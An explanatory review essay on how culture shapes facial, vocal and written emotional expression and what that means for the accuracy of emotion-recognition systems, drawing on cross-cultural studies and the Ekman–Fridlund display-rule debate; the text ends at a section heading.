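# Cultural variation in emotion and its consequences for emotion-recognition systems

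## What do emotion-recognition systems measure?

Emotion-recognition software uses a face, voice or text to assign an emotion to a person or to something they said or wrote. Market researchers use it to test advertisements, companies want it for customer service, and some mental health researchers hope to assess symptoms with it. Most systems apply the same rule to everyone, but how people show emotion varies with their culture, native language, gender, social position and the people they are with. If the rule fits one group less well than another, the system makes more errors for that group.

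### Feeling, showing and concluding

An airline cancels a traveller's flight. She is furious, but the clerk at the desk is not to blame and may still find her a seat, so she smiles, keeps her voice level and says "No problem, thank you." The clerk wrongly concludes that she has taken it well. Her fury is the experience. Her smile, level voice and polite words are the expression. The clerk's conclusion is a judgement about her.

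Observers can also misread a face when nobody is hiding anything. *Context Reconsidered* shows a woman's face cropped from a newspaper photograph, and then the full picture, which shows Serena Williams triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Viewers interpret the same facial expression differently once they know about the match.

Vendors often advertise that they can detect feelings, but their software imitates how people label expressions. The computer scientist Jonathan Gratch gives the example of Affectiva in *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*. The company offered to tell clients "how your customers and viewers feel" from video of a face. Its documentation explained that the algorithm mimics what outside observers who don't know the situation would say the face shows. Gratch objects to the marketing more than to the technology, since expressions carry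 useful information even when they don't reflect feelings.

### Three accounts of emotion

Whether a face can stand in for a feeling depends partly on what an emotion is, and researchers disagree about that.

Basic emotion theorists hold that evolution left humans a limited set of distinct emotions, each with a characteristic signal, bodily response and function. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) reports that these theorists agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. The list has grown since the early work, and *Emotional Expression* (2019), a review from within this tradition, counts more than twenty emotions that people signal. It looks for those signals in movement across several channels rather than in a single static facial expression. Basic emotion theorists expect expressions of the same emotion to vary around a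 prototype. They attribute larger departures to something separate from the emotion, such as a display rule, which is a learned norm about when to show, hide or exaggerate an emotion. On this account, the traveller is angry, and the smile masks the characteristic expression of anger.

Constructionists doubt that anger has a distinctive facial expression. West, Mulligan and Lindquist (2026), who are constructionists themselves, explain the theory in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*. In their account, the brain represents the body's condition as pleasant or unpleasant, and as worked up or calm. It then makes sense of those sensations, in the situation at hand, with concepts that the person has learned from experience and from other people. An episode of anger results from applying the concept "anger". Because concepts and situations vary, constructionists expect instances of anger to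 vary too, and they complain that their rivals treat this variation as mere error.

Dialect theory compares emotional expression to language. In *Toward a Dialect Theory*, Elfenbein, Beaupré and colleagues propose that cultures share most of their expressive signals but add learned variations, and that people are worse at recognizing emotions expressed by someone from a different group. *Vocal communication across cultures* points out a limit to the comparison, which is that frowns will probably never come to function as smiles.

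The theories have different practical consequences for developers. If the basic emotion theorists are right, one rule for inferring feeling from the face could serve everyone, provided the developer can allow for display rules. If dialect theory is right, one rule should work tolerably everywhere and best for the people whose expressions shaped it. If the constructionists are right, any rule that ignores the situation is unlikely to work. The theories may not compete on every point, though. Van Heijst and colleagues conclude that basic emotion theory explains emotion and constructionism explains feeling, two phenomena that the debate tends to conflate.

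### Describing an expression

The Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced in 1978, describes facial movements without interpreting them as emotions. It divides them into numbered action units, each produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles. AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 a raised cheek and AU12 a pulled lip corner; AU6 and AU12 together make a familiar kind of smile. A coder records which units are present and how strong each one is.

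Coders need weeks of training and the work is slow, so researchers have automated much of it. The review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that software agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest that used less controlled pictures, accuracy was below 83%.

Turning action units into an emotion category takes a further rule, and sources give different rules. For anger, Noldus, which sells face-reading software, lists AU4 (lowered brow), AU5 (raised upper lid), AU7 (tightened lid) and AU23 (tightened lips). *Investigating the Role of Culture on Negative Emotion Expressions in the Wild* (Hughson, Javadi and colleagues, 2021) lists AU4, AU5 and AU27 (stretched mouth). *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues,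 2026) lists AU4 with AU7. All three include AU4, but Noldus also lists it for sadness and fear, and people lower their brows when they concentrate, so AU4 alone is weak evidence of anger.

A system can report its result as a category or as a position on scales. Categories come from a list, which may hold six words or nearly thirty. The usual scales are valence, how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, how activated or calm it is; speech researchers often call arousal "activation". Rage and terror are both unpleasant and highly aroused, so these scales cannot separate them. A short list of categories gives mild irritation and rage the same name. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) notes that arousal comes across mainly in the sound of speech and valence more in the words.

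### From a recording to a decision

Suppose the airline has three records of the traveller: a still image from a camera at the desk, a few seconds of her voice from a later phone call, and the sentence "No problem, thank you" from a chat. A developer wants to use these and many other records to build and test an emotion-recognition system.

Researchers first collect recordings or text, and their sources vary widely. For faces, Hughson and colleagues gathered 257 short YouTube clips of anger, contempt and disgust from films, reality television and video blogs. El-Tawil and colleagues trained voice models on 151,654 podcast segments from 2,172 speakers. Customer-service text is harder to get because companies keep their logs private. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) therefore had 179 people write to what they believed was a chatbot, while hidden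 human operators steered the conversations towards pleasant, neutral or unpleasant endings.

Someone then gives each record an answer, called the reference label. In the YouTube collection, annotators judged clips from their own culture, and a label was kept if two of three annotators agreed. Annotators who see the still image of the traveller will probably choose "happy". Others rate her voice for valence and arousal, and a third group picks "gratitude" for her sentence.

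In training, the developer gives most of the labelled records to a learning algorithm and holds some back for testing. Hughson and colleagues first ran OpenFace, which scores the strength of action units from 0 to 5 in every frame. They then fitted a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates the emotions, and kept about a quarter of the clips for testing. Other developers train directly on the pixels. For voice and text, developers usually take a large model that has already learned the patterns of speech or language and adjust it on labelled examples. They can also give a chatbot's underlying model a list of emotions and ask it to choose. Training on labels brings the outputs closer to the labels, and the algorithm has no separate record of what anyone felt.

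If the traveller's records are among those held back, the finished system produces scores for them. Her face might receive 0.80 for happiness, 0.15 for neutral and 0.05 for anger. Her voice might be scored as moderate in arousal and mildly positive in valence, and her sentence might be labelled "gratitude". The 0.80 reflects how well her picture fits the pattern of pictures labelled happy, not that she is 80% happy. Recording conditions can also change the score. Gratch describes a face detector that picked out a portrait of Abraham Lincoln instead of the person in front of it, a reading of AU4 that changed with the lighting, and a mouth saying "cheese" that looks like a smile in a single frame.

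Finally, someone decides what action a score should trigger. The airline might alert a supervisor whenever the anger score exceeds 0.50. The traveller's score of 0.05 triggers no alert, and the airline records a satisfied customer. It is hard to base decisions about one person on such scores. Gratch discusses a large study of reactions to advertisements in which only 17% of video frames showed any expression. Because expressions were so rare, the researchers could predict how well a panel of viewers liked an advertisement but not whether a particular viewer did.

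### Three kinds of reference label

An output counts as correct when it matches the reference label, which can come from an instruction to an actor, from annotators or from the person's own report. For the traveller, "happy" matches the annotators' label but not her own report. If an actor were instructed to play a delighted passenger in her place, "happy" would match the instruction, whatever the actor felt.

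Asking people to act out an emotion is convenient, but others may not recognise it in their faces. In *EmojiHeroVR* (2024), people in virtual-reality headsets re-enacted specified emotions, and annotators recognised the intended one in 71.87% of cases. The rate was between 51% and 58% for anger, fear and disgust. The researchers then discarded every image on which fewer than two of three annotators saw the instructed emotion. This made the labels more reliable, but it also made the test easier by removing the faces that people had found hard to read.

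Annotators' judgements can differ widely from the expresser's own. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked the emotions they believed each post expressed. Annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the writer then labelled the posts. Averaged over the emotions, 38% of the annotators' labels matched the writer's, and the annotators identified only 29% of the emotions the writers had marked. Five large language models from 2024 did no better on the first measure but identified 50% of the marked emotions. Perfect agreement was unlikely with 28 options to choose from. The writers also reported only what their posts expressed, and the annotators' labels may differ even more from what the writers felt while writing.

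The sharpest contrast between observers' ratings and speakers' self-reports comes from voice. El-Tawil and colleagues tested a model on unscripted monologues rated by both observers and the speakers themselves, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. For arousal, the model scored 0.48 against the observers and 0.03 against the speakers. For valence, it scored 0.42 and 0.26. The comparison is slightly uneven because observers rated short segments and speakers rated whole monologues. But the observers' arousal ratings did not agree with the speakers' either, so the model was predicting observers' judgments. For valence, agreement with self-reports reached about 0.6 to 0.8 when speakers discussed something personally important. A language model estimated that importance, so the finding needs confirmation from human judges.

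Self-report is the closest available label for experience, but people can be unaware of an emotion or lack the words for it, and Barrett and colleagues find no pattern in the body or brain that identifies an emotion category dependably enough to check self-reports against. The labelling procedure also matters. Participants in *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (2020) rated their feelings while watching recordings of themselves, which may have nudged them towards an observer's point of view. In *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023), annotators who heard utterances in context gave ratings closer to the speakers' own than those who heard them in random order. It makes sense to keep the labels separate, as *Smile upon the Face but Sadness in the Eyes* (2024) does, with one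 for the emotion a participant reports and another for the expression on the face.

### Counting the errors

An invented example shows how much the choice of label can change a system's apparent quality. A system flags 150 of 1,000 calls as angry. Annotators find anger in 100 of the calls, and the system flagged 60 of those. When asked afterwards, 200 callers say they were angry, and the system flagged 50 of them.

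| Measure | Meaning | Against annotators | Against callers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all calls that the system gets right | 87% | 75% |
| False positive rate | Share of calls without anger that it flags | 10% | 12.5% |
| Missed cases | Share of angry calls that it fails to flag | 40% | 75% |
| Precision | Share of flagged calls that are angry | 40% | 33% |

The system's outputs are the same in both columns of figures. Accuracy is the least informative of these measures when the emotion is uncommon. A system that never flagged anyone would score 90% against the annotators, better than the 87% in the table, but would miss every angry caller. Researchers often report recall, the share of real cases that a system finds, which is 100% minus the share it misses.

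People scowl in roughly 25% of their angry moments, Barrett told The Times for *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019). A rule that equates scowling with anger will therefore miss about three angry people in four. A system has to judge how likely a scowling person is to be angry, which Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference and write as a conditional probability, p(anger | scowl). This probability, the rule's precision, can't be calculated from the 25% figure alone because it also depends on how common anger is and how often people scowl for other reasons.

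Suppose that software labels every scowling face as angry, and that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are angry and 25 of them scowl. If 5% of the other 900 scowl in concentration, the software also labels those 45 people as angry, so only 25 of the 70 people it labels angry, or 36%, are angry. In a second group with the same rate of anger and of scowling when angry, but where 10% of the others scowl in concentration, the share drops to 22% and the false positive rate doubles, even though the software applies the same rule.

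## Do faces show emotion in the same way everywhere?

A developer can use one rule for every face, such as "a scowl means anger", only if people everywhere connect scowls with anger. Since the 1960s psychologists have tested such connections mainly by showing photographs of posed faces to people in different countries. Ekman (1999), in *Facial Expressions*, pooled the results from 21 literate countries, where viewers picked one word for each face from a list of six to ten. Most viewers picked the expected word for happy, sad and disgusted faces in all 21 countries, for surprised faces in 20, for fearful faces in 19 and for angry faces in 18.

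Those viewers could have learned the expressions from films, magazines or one another. Ekman therefore went to Papua New Guinea in 1967 to work with the South Fore. By his account, most of them had met few or no outsiders, and they had never seen a photograph or a film.

### Pointing at faces in Papua New Guinea

Ekman and his colleagues published two tests with the Fore, and the earlier one, from 1969, gave mixed results. Viewers chose an emotion word from a list for each face. The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the figures. Among people tested in the Fore language, 82% chose the expected word for the happy face, but only 44% to 54% did so for disgust, surprise, anger and fear. For the sad face, 56% chose anger.

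The Fore had no written language, and Ekman thought a list read aloud was hard to keep in mind. In the study he published with Wallace Friesen in 1971, an interpreter read out a short story and the listener pointed to the photograph that fitted it. Adults chose among three photographs and children between two. Ekman had collected the story themes by asking Fore people what might have led to each expression. In the sadness story, someone's child has died. In the fear story, a wild pig stands in the doorway of a house, and the person inside is alone in the village without a knife, axe or bow.

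An adult who guessed would be right 33% of the time. The adults did far better on most faces. Depending on which other photographs lay beside the target, 86% to 100% chose correctly for happiness, 82% to 87% for anger, 69% to 87% for sadness, 77% to 89% for disgust and 65% to 71% for surprise. For fear, 64% to 87% chose correctly when the surprise face was absent, and 28% to 52% when it was present.

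Ekman also filmed Fore people acting out the stories, and American viewers could identify the intended emotions, except that they too mixed up fear and surprise. Karl Heider and Eleanor Rosch then repeated the story task with the Dani of West Irian, expecting to prove Ekman wrong, and got nearly the same results. Their replication makes it less likely that an experimenter unwittingly steered the answers.

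### Asking for a word instead

The Hadza are hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020) showed six posed faces to 43 Hadza adults and 45 adults in the United States. Participants said in their own words what the person in each photo was feeling, a method called free labelling. The US participants gave the predicted emotion word or a synonym 73% of the time, and the Hadza 24%. The rate was 25% among the 17 Hadza participants who had no schooling and spoke little Swahili, and so had less contact with other groups.

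Part of the gap comes from the kind of answer people gave. The Hadza described actions, such as looking or crying, in 49% of their answers, compared with 6% for the Americans. Of the Hadza who saw the pouting face, 42% said the person was crying and only 12% used a word for sadness. "Crying" doesn't count as an emotion word, although it is a reasonable reading of a pout. But 17% also said "crying" for the wrinkled nose that is supposed to show disgust, so the action words didn't clearly distinguish the faces either.

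Vocabulary also matters. Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a dictionary of Hadzane, the Hadza language. Two-thirds of the Hadza used *ofa-*, their word for anger, for the scowl, and about the same share of the Americans called it anger. But the Hadza also used *ofa-* more than any other emotion word for the pout, the gasp and the wrinkled nose, so their agreement on the scowl is weaker evidence of a shared signal than it first appears.

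The photographs gave the American group an advantage. They showed African Americans, and the researchers had kept only pictures in which at least 75% of a sample of Americans saw the intended emotion. A test using faces made by Hadza people, and kept only if other Hadza people agreed on the emotion, might have narrowed or reversed the gap.

In a second experiment, 54 Hadza adults heard a short story containing an emotion word and chose between two faces. When one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, they chose the expected one 77% to 80% of the time. When the two faces matched in both valence and arousal, as a scowl and a fearful gasp do, they chose the expected one 64% of the time, compared with 87% for Americans and 50% expected by chance. The Hadza did best on fear, at 72%. Those with the least outside contact still beat chance on fear but not on anger or disgust. Gendron and colleagues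 do not treat this as evidence of a universal fear expression, because only 7% of the Hadza had called the same kind of face afraid in the first experiment. Their reading is reasonable, but the result also shows that the faces had some meaning for people who had no ready word for them.

### Sorting and pointing again

Sorting photographs requires even less language. Popular Science's *Facial Expressions Aren’t As Universal As Scientists Have Thought* describes a 2014 study in which Himba people, who farm and herd in Namibia, sorted 36 photographs of six people in six poses. Some sorted freely, while others first heard the emotion categories. The free sorters' piles differed from a Western group's. The piles made by those who had heard the categories were closer to the Western ones, so the experimenters' words accounted for some of the agreement.

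Research in the Trobriand Islands, off Papua New Guinea, came closest to repeating Ekman's method. For *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues worked there without interpreters. The two fieldworkers learned the local language, Kilivila, and lived on the islands, one for 21 months and the other for seven. The researchers showed each of 68 children and adolescents six photographs of faces, named one emotion and asked the child to touch the face of the person who felt it. They gave 113 Spanish children the same task. The Trobrianders chose the predicted face 32% of the time and the Spaniards 93%, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

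The table sets these results beside the Hadza ones. Each figure is the percentage of answers that matched the prediction.

| Face and predicted emotion | Hadza, own words | US, own words | Trobriand, pointing | Spain, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, happiness | 44 | 78 | 58 | 100 |
| Scowl, anger | 67 | 69 | 7 | 91 |
| Pout, sadness | 12 | 76 | 46 | 98 |
| Gasp, fear | 7 | 67 | 31 | 93 |
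| Wrinkled nose, disgust | 0 | 69 | 25 | 83 |
| Wide eyes, surprise | 15 | 76 | not tested | not tested |

Hadza participants matched the scowl to the expected emotion more often than any other face, while Trobrianders matched it least often. When Trobriand children heard the word for anger, 30% touched the gasping face and only 7% the scowl. They matched the smile to happiness more often, and might have done so more often still if the set had not included a neutral photograph, which 23% chose for happiness. With 36 young people on Matemo Island in Mozambique, the same team found 56% agreement for happiness and 22% to 53% for the other emotions. Moving faces gave much the same results as still ones.

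Ekman wrote that it would count against his view if most people in one country judged a face angry and most people in another judged it afraid, but that this had never happened. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, reply that it now has, because Trobrianders understand the gasping "fear" face as a threat. The pointing task alone doesn't establish that, since the children chose the gasping face about equally often for anger, fear and disgust. Patterson and colleagues rely on separate research for the claim. Ekman's own 1969 data come closer to meeting his criterion. In those data, 56% of the people tested in the Fore language saw anger in the face that most Americans, Brazilians and Japanese called sad, but most of the Fore tested in Pidgin called it sad too.

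### Why a short list raises agreement

In a forced-choice task, viewers pick from a few words or faces that the researcher supplies, which can produce agreement in several ways. Crivelli and colleagues point out that a viewer who can tell only that a face looks unpleasant and agitated can narrow the six usual words to afraid, angry and disgusted. A viewer guessing among these three words will be right a third of the time, twice the rate for blind guessing, without having recognised any particular emotion. Smiles are even easier to match. A smile is usually the only clearly pleasant face on offer, so anyone who can tell pleasant from unpleasant will match it to happiness.

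People can also work by elimination, giving a leftover face the word they haven't used yet, or they may settle on the best of several poor options. When the task includes a story, they can match behaviour to the situation, for instance by choosing wide eyes for someone who needs to watch a dangerous pig. Gendron and colleagues cite experiments in which such tasks made invented emotion categories, paired with made-up sounds, look universal.

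A standard correction removes the part of a score that guessing would produce. If people choose among *k* options and the share of expected answers is *p*, the corrected score is

(*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

Correcting for guesses between two faces lowers the Hadza figure from 64% to 28% and the American figure from 87% to 74%, close to the 24% and 73% from free labelling. So when the two faces match in valence and arousal and the scores are corrected for guessing, the choice task gives nearly the same results as free labelling. The correction lowers the Fore adults' score less, from 90% with three photographs to 85%. But the formula corrects only for blind guessing. It doesn't remove the help people get from telling pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, which the Fore task did not control for.

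Ekman has two replies. If the listed words had nothing to do with the faces, people would have scattered their answers, and they didn't. Free labelling has also produced high agreement in some places. James Russell, one of Ekman's main critics, had Greeks, Japanese and English-speaking Canadians use their own words for faces showing six emotions. The most common word was the predicted one in 17 of the 18 combinations of group and emotion. The exception was the fear face, which the Japanese most often called surprised.

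Both replies have merit, but they apply mostly to societies that share schooling and mass media. Forced choice raises everyone's score, but it cannot explain the Trobriand result either, because the Spanish children did the same task and scored almost three times as high.

The extent of the Fore's outside contact is therefore important, and accounts of it conflict. Gendron and colleagues describe the Fore as having sustained dealings with settlers and missionaries in a territory under foreign rule. In their own data, Hadza participants with some schooling chose the gasping face for fear more often than those with none, which suggests that schooling can matter.

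### Recognising one's own group

People also read emotions better in faces from their own group than in faces from elsewhere. Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined many earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002). People everywhere did better than chance, but they were more accurate when they shared a nation, ethnic group or region with the person they were judging. Psychologists call this the in-group advantage. It was smaller between groups with more exposure to each other, as measured by whether they lived in the same country, how near they were and how much they telephoned each other. Members of majority groups were also worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them. This fits the idea that people learn to read the faces of those they have to deal with, although power and prejudice could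 also play a part.

An in-group advantage might come from the perceiver, who makes less effort with outsiders, or from the expresser, whose face moves a little differently. Dialect theory predicts the second. Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition* by building whole faces from only the left or right half of a photograph. People in the United States, India and Japan judged faces from all three countries. The in-group advantage was larger for faces made from left halves. Bias against foreigners should affect both versions of a foreign face equally, so the difference suggests that some of the advantage comes from the expressions themselves.

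The 2007 statement of dialect theory rests on more direct evidence from a study of students in Quebec and Gabon. The students heard a scenario and posed the matching expression, and coders recorded their action units. In their review, Gallant and colleagues report that the two groups used different muscles for some of the same emotions. The differences were larger for anger, contempt, happiness, sadness, serenity and shame, which arise mainly between people, than for fear and disgust. This pattern makes sense if dialects develop as people communicate. It also means that a system trained on one group's expressions of anger may transfer less well to the other group than one trained on its expressions of disgust, though the study did not test any software.

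### What people's faces do

Recognition studies provide little evidence of how often people make these faces. Gallant and colleagues searched three databases and found only 21 articles that compared the production of expressions across cultures. Fourteen studied spontaneous expressions, four studied posed ones, one studied both, and two used pictures from the internet. They conclude that spontaneous expressions are largely the same across cultures and that posed ones vary more.

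The review's own table is more mixed than the conclusion. Eight of the 14 studies of spontaneous expressions and all four studies of posed ones found some cultural difference. The two groups of studies differ mostly in the kind of difference they found. In the spontaneous studies, people tended to make similar movements but with different frequency or strength. In one experiment, researchers gently restrained infants' arms and showed them a growling toy gorilla. American infants lowered their brows more than Japanese and Chinese infants did. A much larger study recorded 740,984 people in 12 countries as they watched commercials, and found more brow furrowing in individualist countries, where people put more weight on personal goals than on the group. This matters for software because the furrowed brow is AU4, which is part of every recipe for anger in the previous section.

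The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Olympic athletes. Winners from different regions made similar faces when the match ended, and so did losers. Within the next few seconds, athletes from more collectivist countries masked their expressions more, as a display rule would predict. This sequence supports a shared first reaction that people then adjust. However, samples of 84 athletes, 98 students and 72 infants each appear in two of the articles, apparently because researchers analysed the same people twice, so there is less evidence than a count of the articles would suggest.

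The facial movements people use to pose an emotion vary across cultures. In one study, 108 students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States posed expressions of 22 emotions. The researchers found a core of movements shared across the countries for each emotion, and 104 local additions, or "accents", such as an open-mouthed pucker for positive emotions in India and a lowered head for negative ones in China. In another study, 65 Japanese adults could copy photographs of the standard Western expressions, but their faces often departed from the standard when they acted out a scenario. For disgust, they left out the wrinkled nose, although they were able to make that movement.

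In the fairest comparison, the same Chinese and Dutch students posed anger and disgust and also recalled events that had made them feel those emotions. The Chinese students' expressions were less distinct from one another than the Dutch students', and the two groups differed less when recalling events than when posing. This is only one study of two emotions, but if the findings hold up, data sets of posed faces will exaggerate how differently groups look in ordinary life, and systems trained on one country's poses will learn that country's style of expression.

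### Hundreds of thousands of imitated faces

Large machine-learning studies give more support to the idea that facial expressions have shared meanings across cultures. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) collected data in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Each of 5,833 participants saw some of 4,659 photographs of varied expressions and imitated them in front of a webcam, producing 423,193 imitations in total. Participants also judged what the person in each photograph was feeling by choosing from 48 emotions and mental states and rating each choice from 0 to 100. Nearly 8,000 other people then rated the imitations made in their own country.

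A viewer may judge a face partly by the person's age, sex, skin colour or surroundings. Because random participants imitated each photograph, those features no longer went with any particular expression. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the average ratings for the original photograph from an imitation. The network had to rely on facial movement, the only thing that imitations of the same photograph had in common.

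It also made a separate prediction for each of the 48 concepts in each of the six countries, 288 in all, without any information on which words were translations of each other. If it linked the same movement to "anger" in English and to the corresponding word in Amharic, that was because people in both countries had used those words for that movement.

The analysis found 28 dimensions, or patterns of facial movement that people in at least one country reliably associated with a distinct set of emotions. Brooks and colleagues count 21 of them as strongly universal. Twelve of these, including anger, fear, disgust, joy and sadness, matched the direct translation in all six countries. Four matched a near-synonym, such as "contemplation" in some countries and "doubt" in others. The other five were consistent in direction but not statistically significant in Ethiopia, which had the fewest participants.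 One of the remaining seven dimensions conveyed awkwardness in three countries, determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela. The average across countries accounted for 63% of the variation in the dimensions' meanings. The other 37% combines cultural difference, imperfect translation and sampling error, which the study can't separate.

Earlier, in 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues published a study of millions of videos from 144 countries. According to Brooks and colleagues, software scored 16 kinds of facial expression, and each tended to occur in similar social contexts around the world. This result is an important complement to the photograph studies because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing from a list. Its weak point is that the software was trained on one culture's ratings of faces. The study can therefore show that movements which look like amusement to those raters occur in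 similar settings elsewhere, but not that local viewers would call them amusement or that the people in the videos were amused.

Both studies involve commercial interests. Cowen's co-authors in 2021 included researchers at Google, and several of the imitation study's authors, including Cowen, worked at Hume AI, a company that builds emotion-recognition technology. A finding that expressions have consistent meanings is good for that business. These interests don't justify dismissing the results, and Brooks and colleagues have published summary data and code, but independent replication would be more valuable here than usual.

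The imitation study's design also limits what it can show. Participants copied faces that the researchers had chosen, and only 286 of the original photographs came from searches in Chinese, so expressions peculiar to one place had little chance of appearing. Copying may also remove local accents, and Elfenbein and Ambady found higher cross-cultural accuracy in studies that used imitated expressions. Nearly all participants had a computer and an internet connection. The result suggests that people in connected societies interpret a wide range of expressions similarly, whatever the original reason. It therefore doesn't contradict the Hadza and Trobriand studies.

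### From a feeling to a face

Even if people everywhere interpreted facial expressions the same way, that would not let a system infer what someone feels. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence linking faces to feelings. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but also express the same emotion in many other ways and make the same face for different reasons.

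A later meta-analysis, by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, pooled studies that had both coded people's faces and asked them what they felt. Patterson and colleagues describe the agreement between the facial expressions and the reported feelings as modest to low. They also describe an experiment on surprise. Participants walked down a bare corridor to a laboratory and did some tasks there. When they left by the same door, they stepped into a small bright-green room with a red chair where the corridor had been. Nearly all said they were very surprised and that their faces had shown it, but only 5% had made the predicted expression.

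Ekman points to research with better results. In a study he carried out with Erika Rosenberg, people who had help recalling what they felt at specific moments gave reports that corresponded closely with their expressions. Willibald Ruch found high correlations among Germans when he compared each person with himself or herself and aggregated the data. The weak averages still stand, because these findings concern a narrower question. A person's face may reflect changes in that person's feelings quite well and still be a poor guide to whether he or she is angrier than a stranger. A system at an airline desk usually has to make the second, harder kind of judgment.

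### What each side can claim

The degree to which expressions vary across cultures does not establish whether they evolved or were learned, although researchers on both sides sometimes treat similarity as proof of evolution and difference as proof of learning. Patterson and colleagues note that evolution can produce variety and that cultural practices can spread until they are nearly uniform. Ekman thinks natural selection is the more likely cause of shared expressions, but he accepts that people might learn some of them through experiences common to all humans.

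Supporters of universality can fairly claim that people nearly everywhere distinguish pleasant from unpleasant faces, that spontaneous expressions have much in common, and that people in connected societies agree about many more than six expressions. Critics can fairly respond that this agreement falls sharply in several small-scale societies, especially when participants aren't given emotion words, and that a face is weak evidence of a feeling even among people who agree on what the face conveys.

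Much of the remaining debate is about how much agreement is enough to call an expression universal. In Burkina Faso, Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins found that people with little outside contact gave the predicted answer 47.5% of the time, ranging from 30% for fear to 84% for happiness. Guessing would have produced 12.5%, so the result supports some shared recognition, but it is well below the 70% to 90% that Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, who are sympathetic to universality, suggested as a standard. Beating chance by that margin is a substantial finding for a theory of human evolution, though an emotion-recognition system whose labels matched people's own readings at the same rate would be wrong more than half the time.

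## Does culture change what people feel, or only what they show?

A traveller whose face shows little anger may be hiding it, or may not be very angry. The difference matters when developers adjust emotion-recognition software for culture. If people in one group feel as much anger as others but show less of it, a developer could raise the anger scores for that group. If they show less because they feel less, the same adjustment would make the software report anger they didn't feel.

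Ekman and Friesen held that culture mainly changes what people show. They attributed cultural differences to display rules, which Ekman (1993) describes as specifying who can show which emotions, to whom and when. In their theory, an emotion triggers much the same facial movements in everyone unless a display rule alters them.

### Stress films in Tokyo and California

Display rules became famous through an experiment that Ekman and Friesen reported in 1972. They chose Japan because its people had a reputation for being inscrutable, and they hoped to show that this came from masking emotions. Students in Tokyo and California watched a neutral travelogue and stressful films of surgery and accidents while a hidden camera recorded their faces. When the students watched alone, Ekman reports, both groups made virtually the same facial movements at the same moments. When a scientist in a white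 coat sat with them during a stressful film, the Japanese students showed more positive and fewer negative expressions than the Americans.

The team also played the recordings to people in both countries, who guessed whether each student was watching a stressful film. They guessed equally well for Japanese and American students. Ekman realized they could have done so even if the two groups had reacted with different expressions, such as disgust in every Japanese student and sadness in every American, so his team measured the students' facial movements too.

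Many accounts of the experiment describe only two conditions, alone and with the experimenter. These include *Cultural similarities and differences in display rules* (Matsumoto, 1990) and the review by Gallant and colleagues. In the 1990s, the psychologist Alan Fridlund, a former coauthor of Ekman's, drew attention to a third condition. In *Inside-Out*, Crivelli and Fridlund take the experiment's sequence from Friesen's doctoral dissertation, and that sequence differs from the one Ekman gives.

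| Stage | Crivelli and Fridlund's account | Ekman's account | Japanese and American faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Film, alone | Film, alone | Alike |
| Second | Film, with the experimenter | Interview with the experimenter | Alike |
| Third | Film again, with an interview during it | Film, with the experimenter | Different |

If Crivelli and Fridlund are right, sitting beside an authority figure did not make the Japanese students hide anything. They smiled more only when someone was talking to them, possibly out of ordinary courtesy. Ekman replies that the interview aroused too little negative emotion for anyone to need to hide it, so he would expect no difference at that stage. His reply holds only if his account of the sequence is correct, and the other account is better documented because it comes from the dissertation.

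The display-rule explanation for the different faces also requires that both groups felt the same emotions. The students reported their feelings afterwards, but Ekman's team never analysed the reports, because Ekman reasoned that students who masked distress in front of an authority figure would also understate it on that figure's questionnaire. He relied instead on earlier research by Richard Lazarus, in which the films produced the same physiological response in Japanese and American viewers. This is weak support because no known bodily pattern reliably identifies a particular emotion. Crivelli and Fridlund think it nearly inconceivable that two groups with different attitudes to authority and to being studied felt identical emotions.

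Fridlund also doubts that a person alone is free of social influence. *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* (Fridlund, 2015) describes experiments in which the smiles of people sitting alone changed when they believed a friend was taking part in another room. Ekman accepted in 1997 that some people may follow display rules in private. This accommodates the new findings, but it weakens his own experiment, which treated people's expressions when alone as the natural baseline for measuring the effect of culture.

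Fridlund rejects the idea of a natural face. In his behavioural ecology view, facial displays are tools for influencing other people. People use a "sad" face to ask for help and an "angry" face to warn someone off, whatever they feel. He cites research in which people matched faces to messages such as "back off or I'll attack" as readily as to emotion words. Agreement on emotion words therefore doesn't prove that faces express feelings, though the research doesn't show which description is correct. On Fridlund's account, the smiling Japanese students were dealing politely with an interviewer, not covering up a truer expression.

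### Athletes and small children

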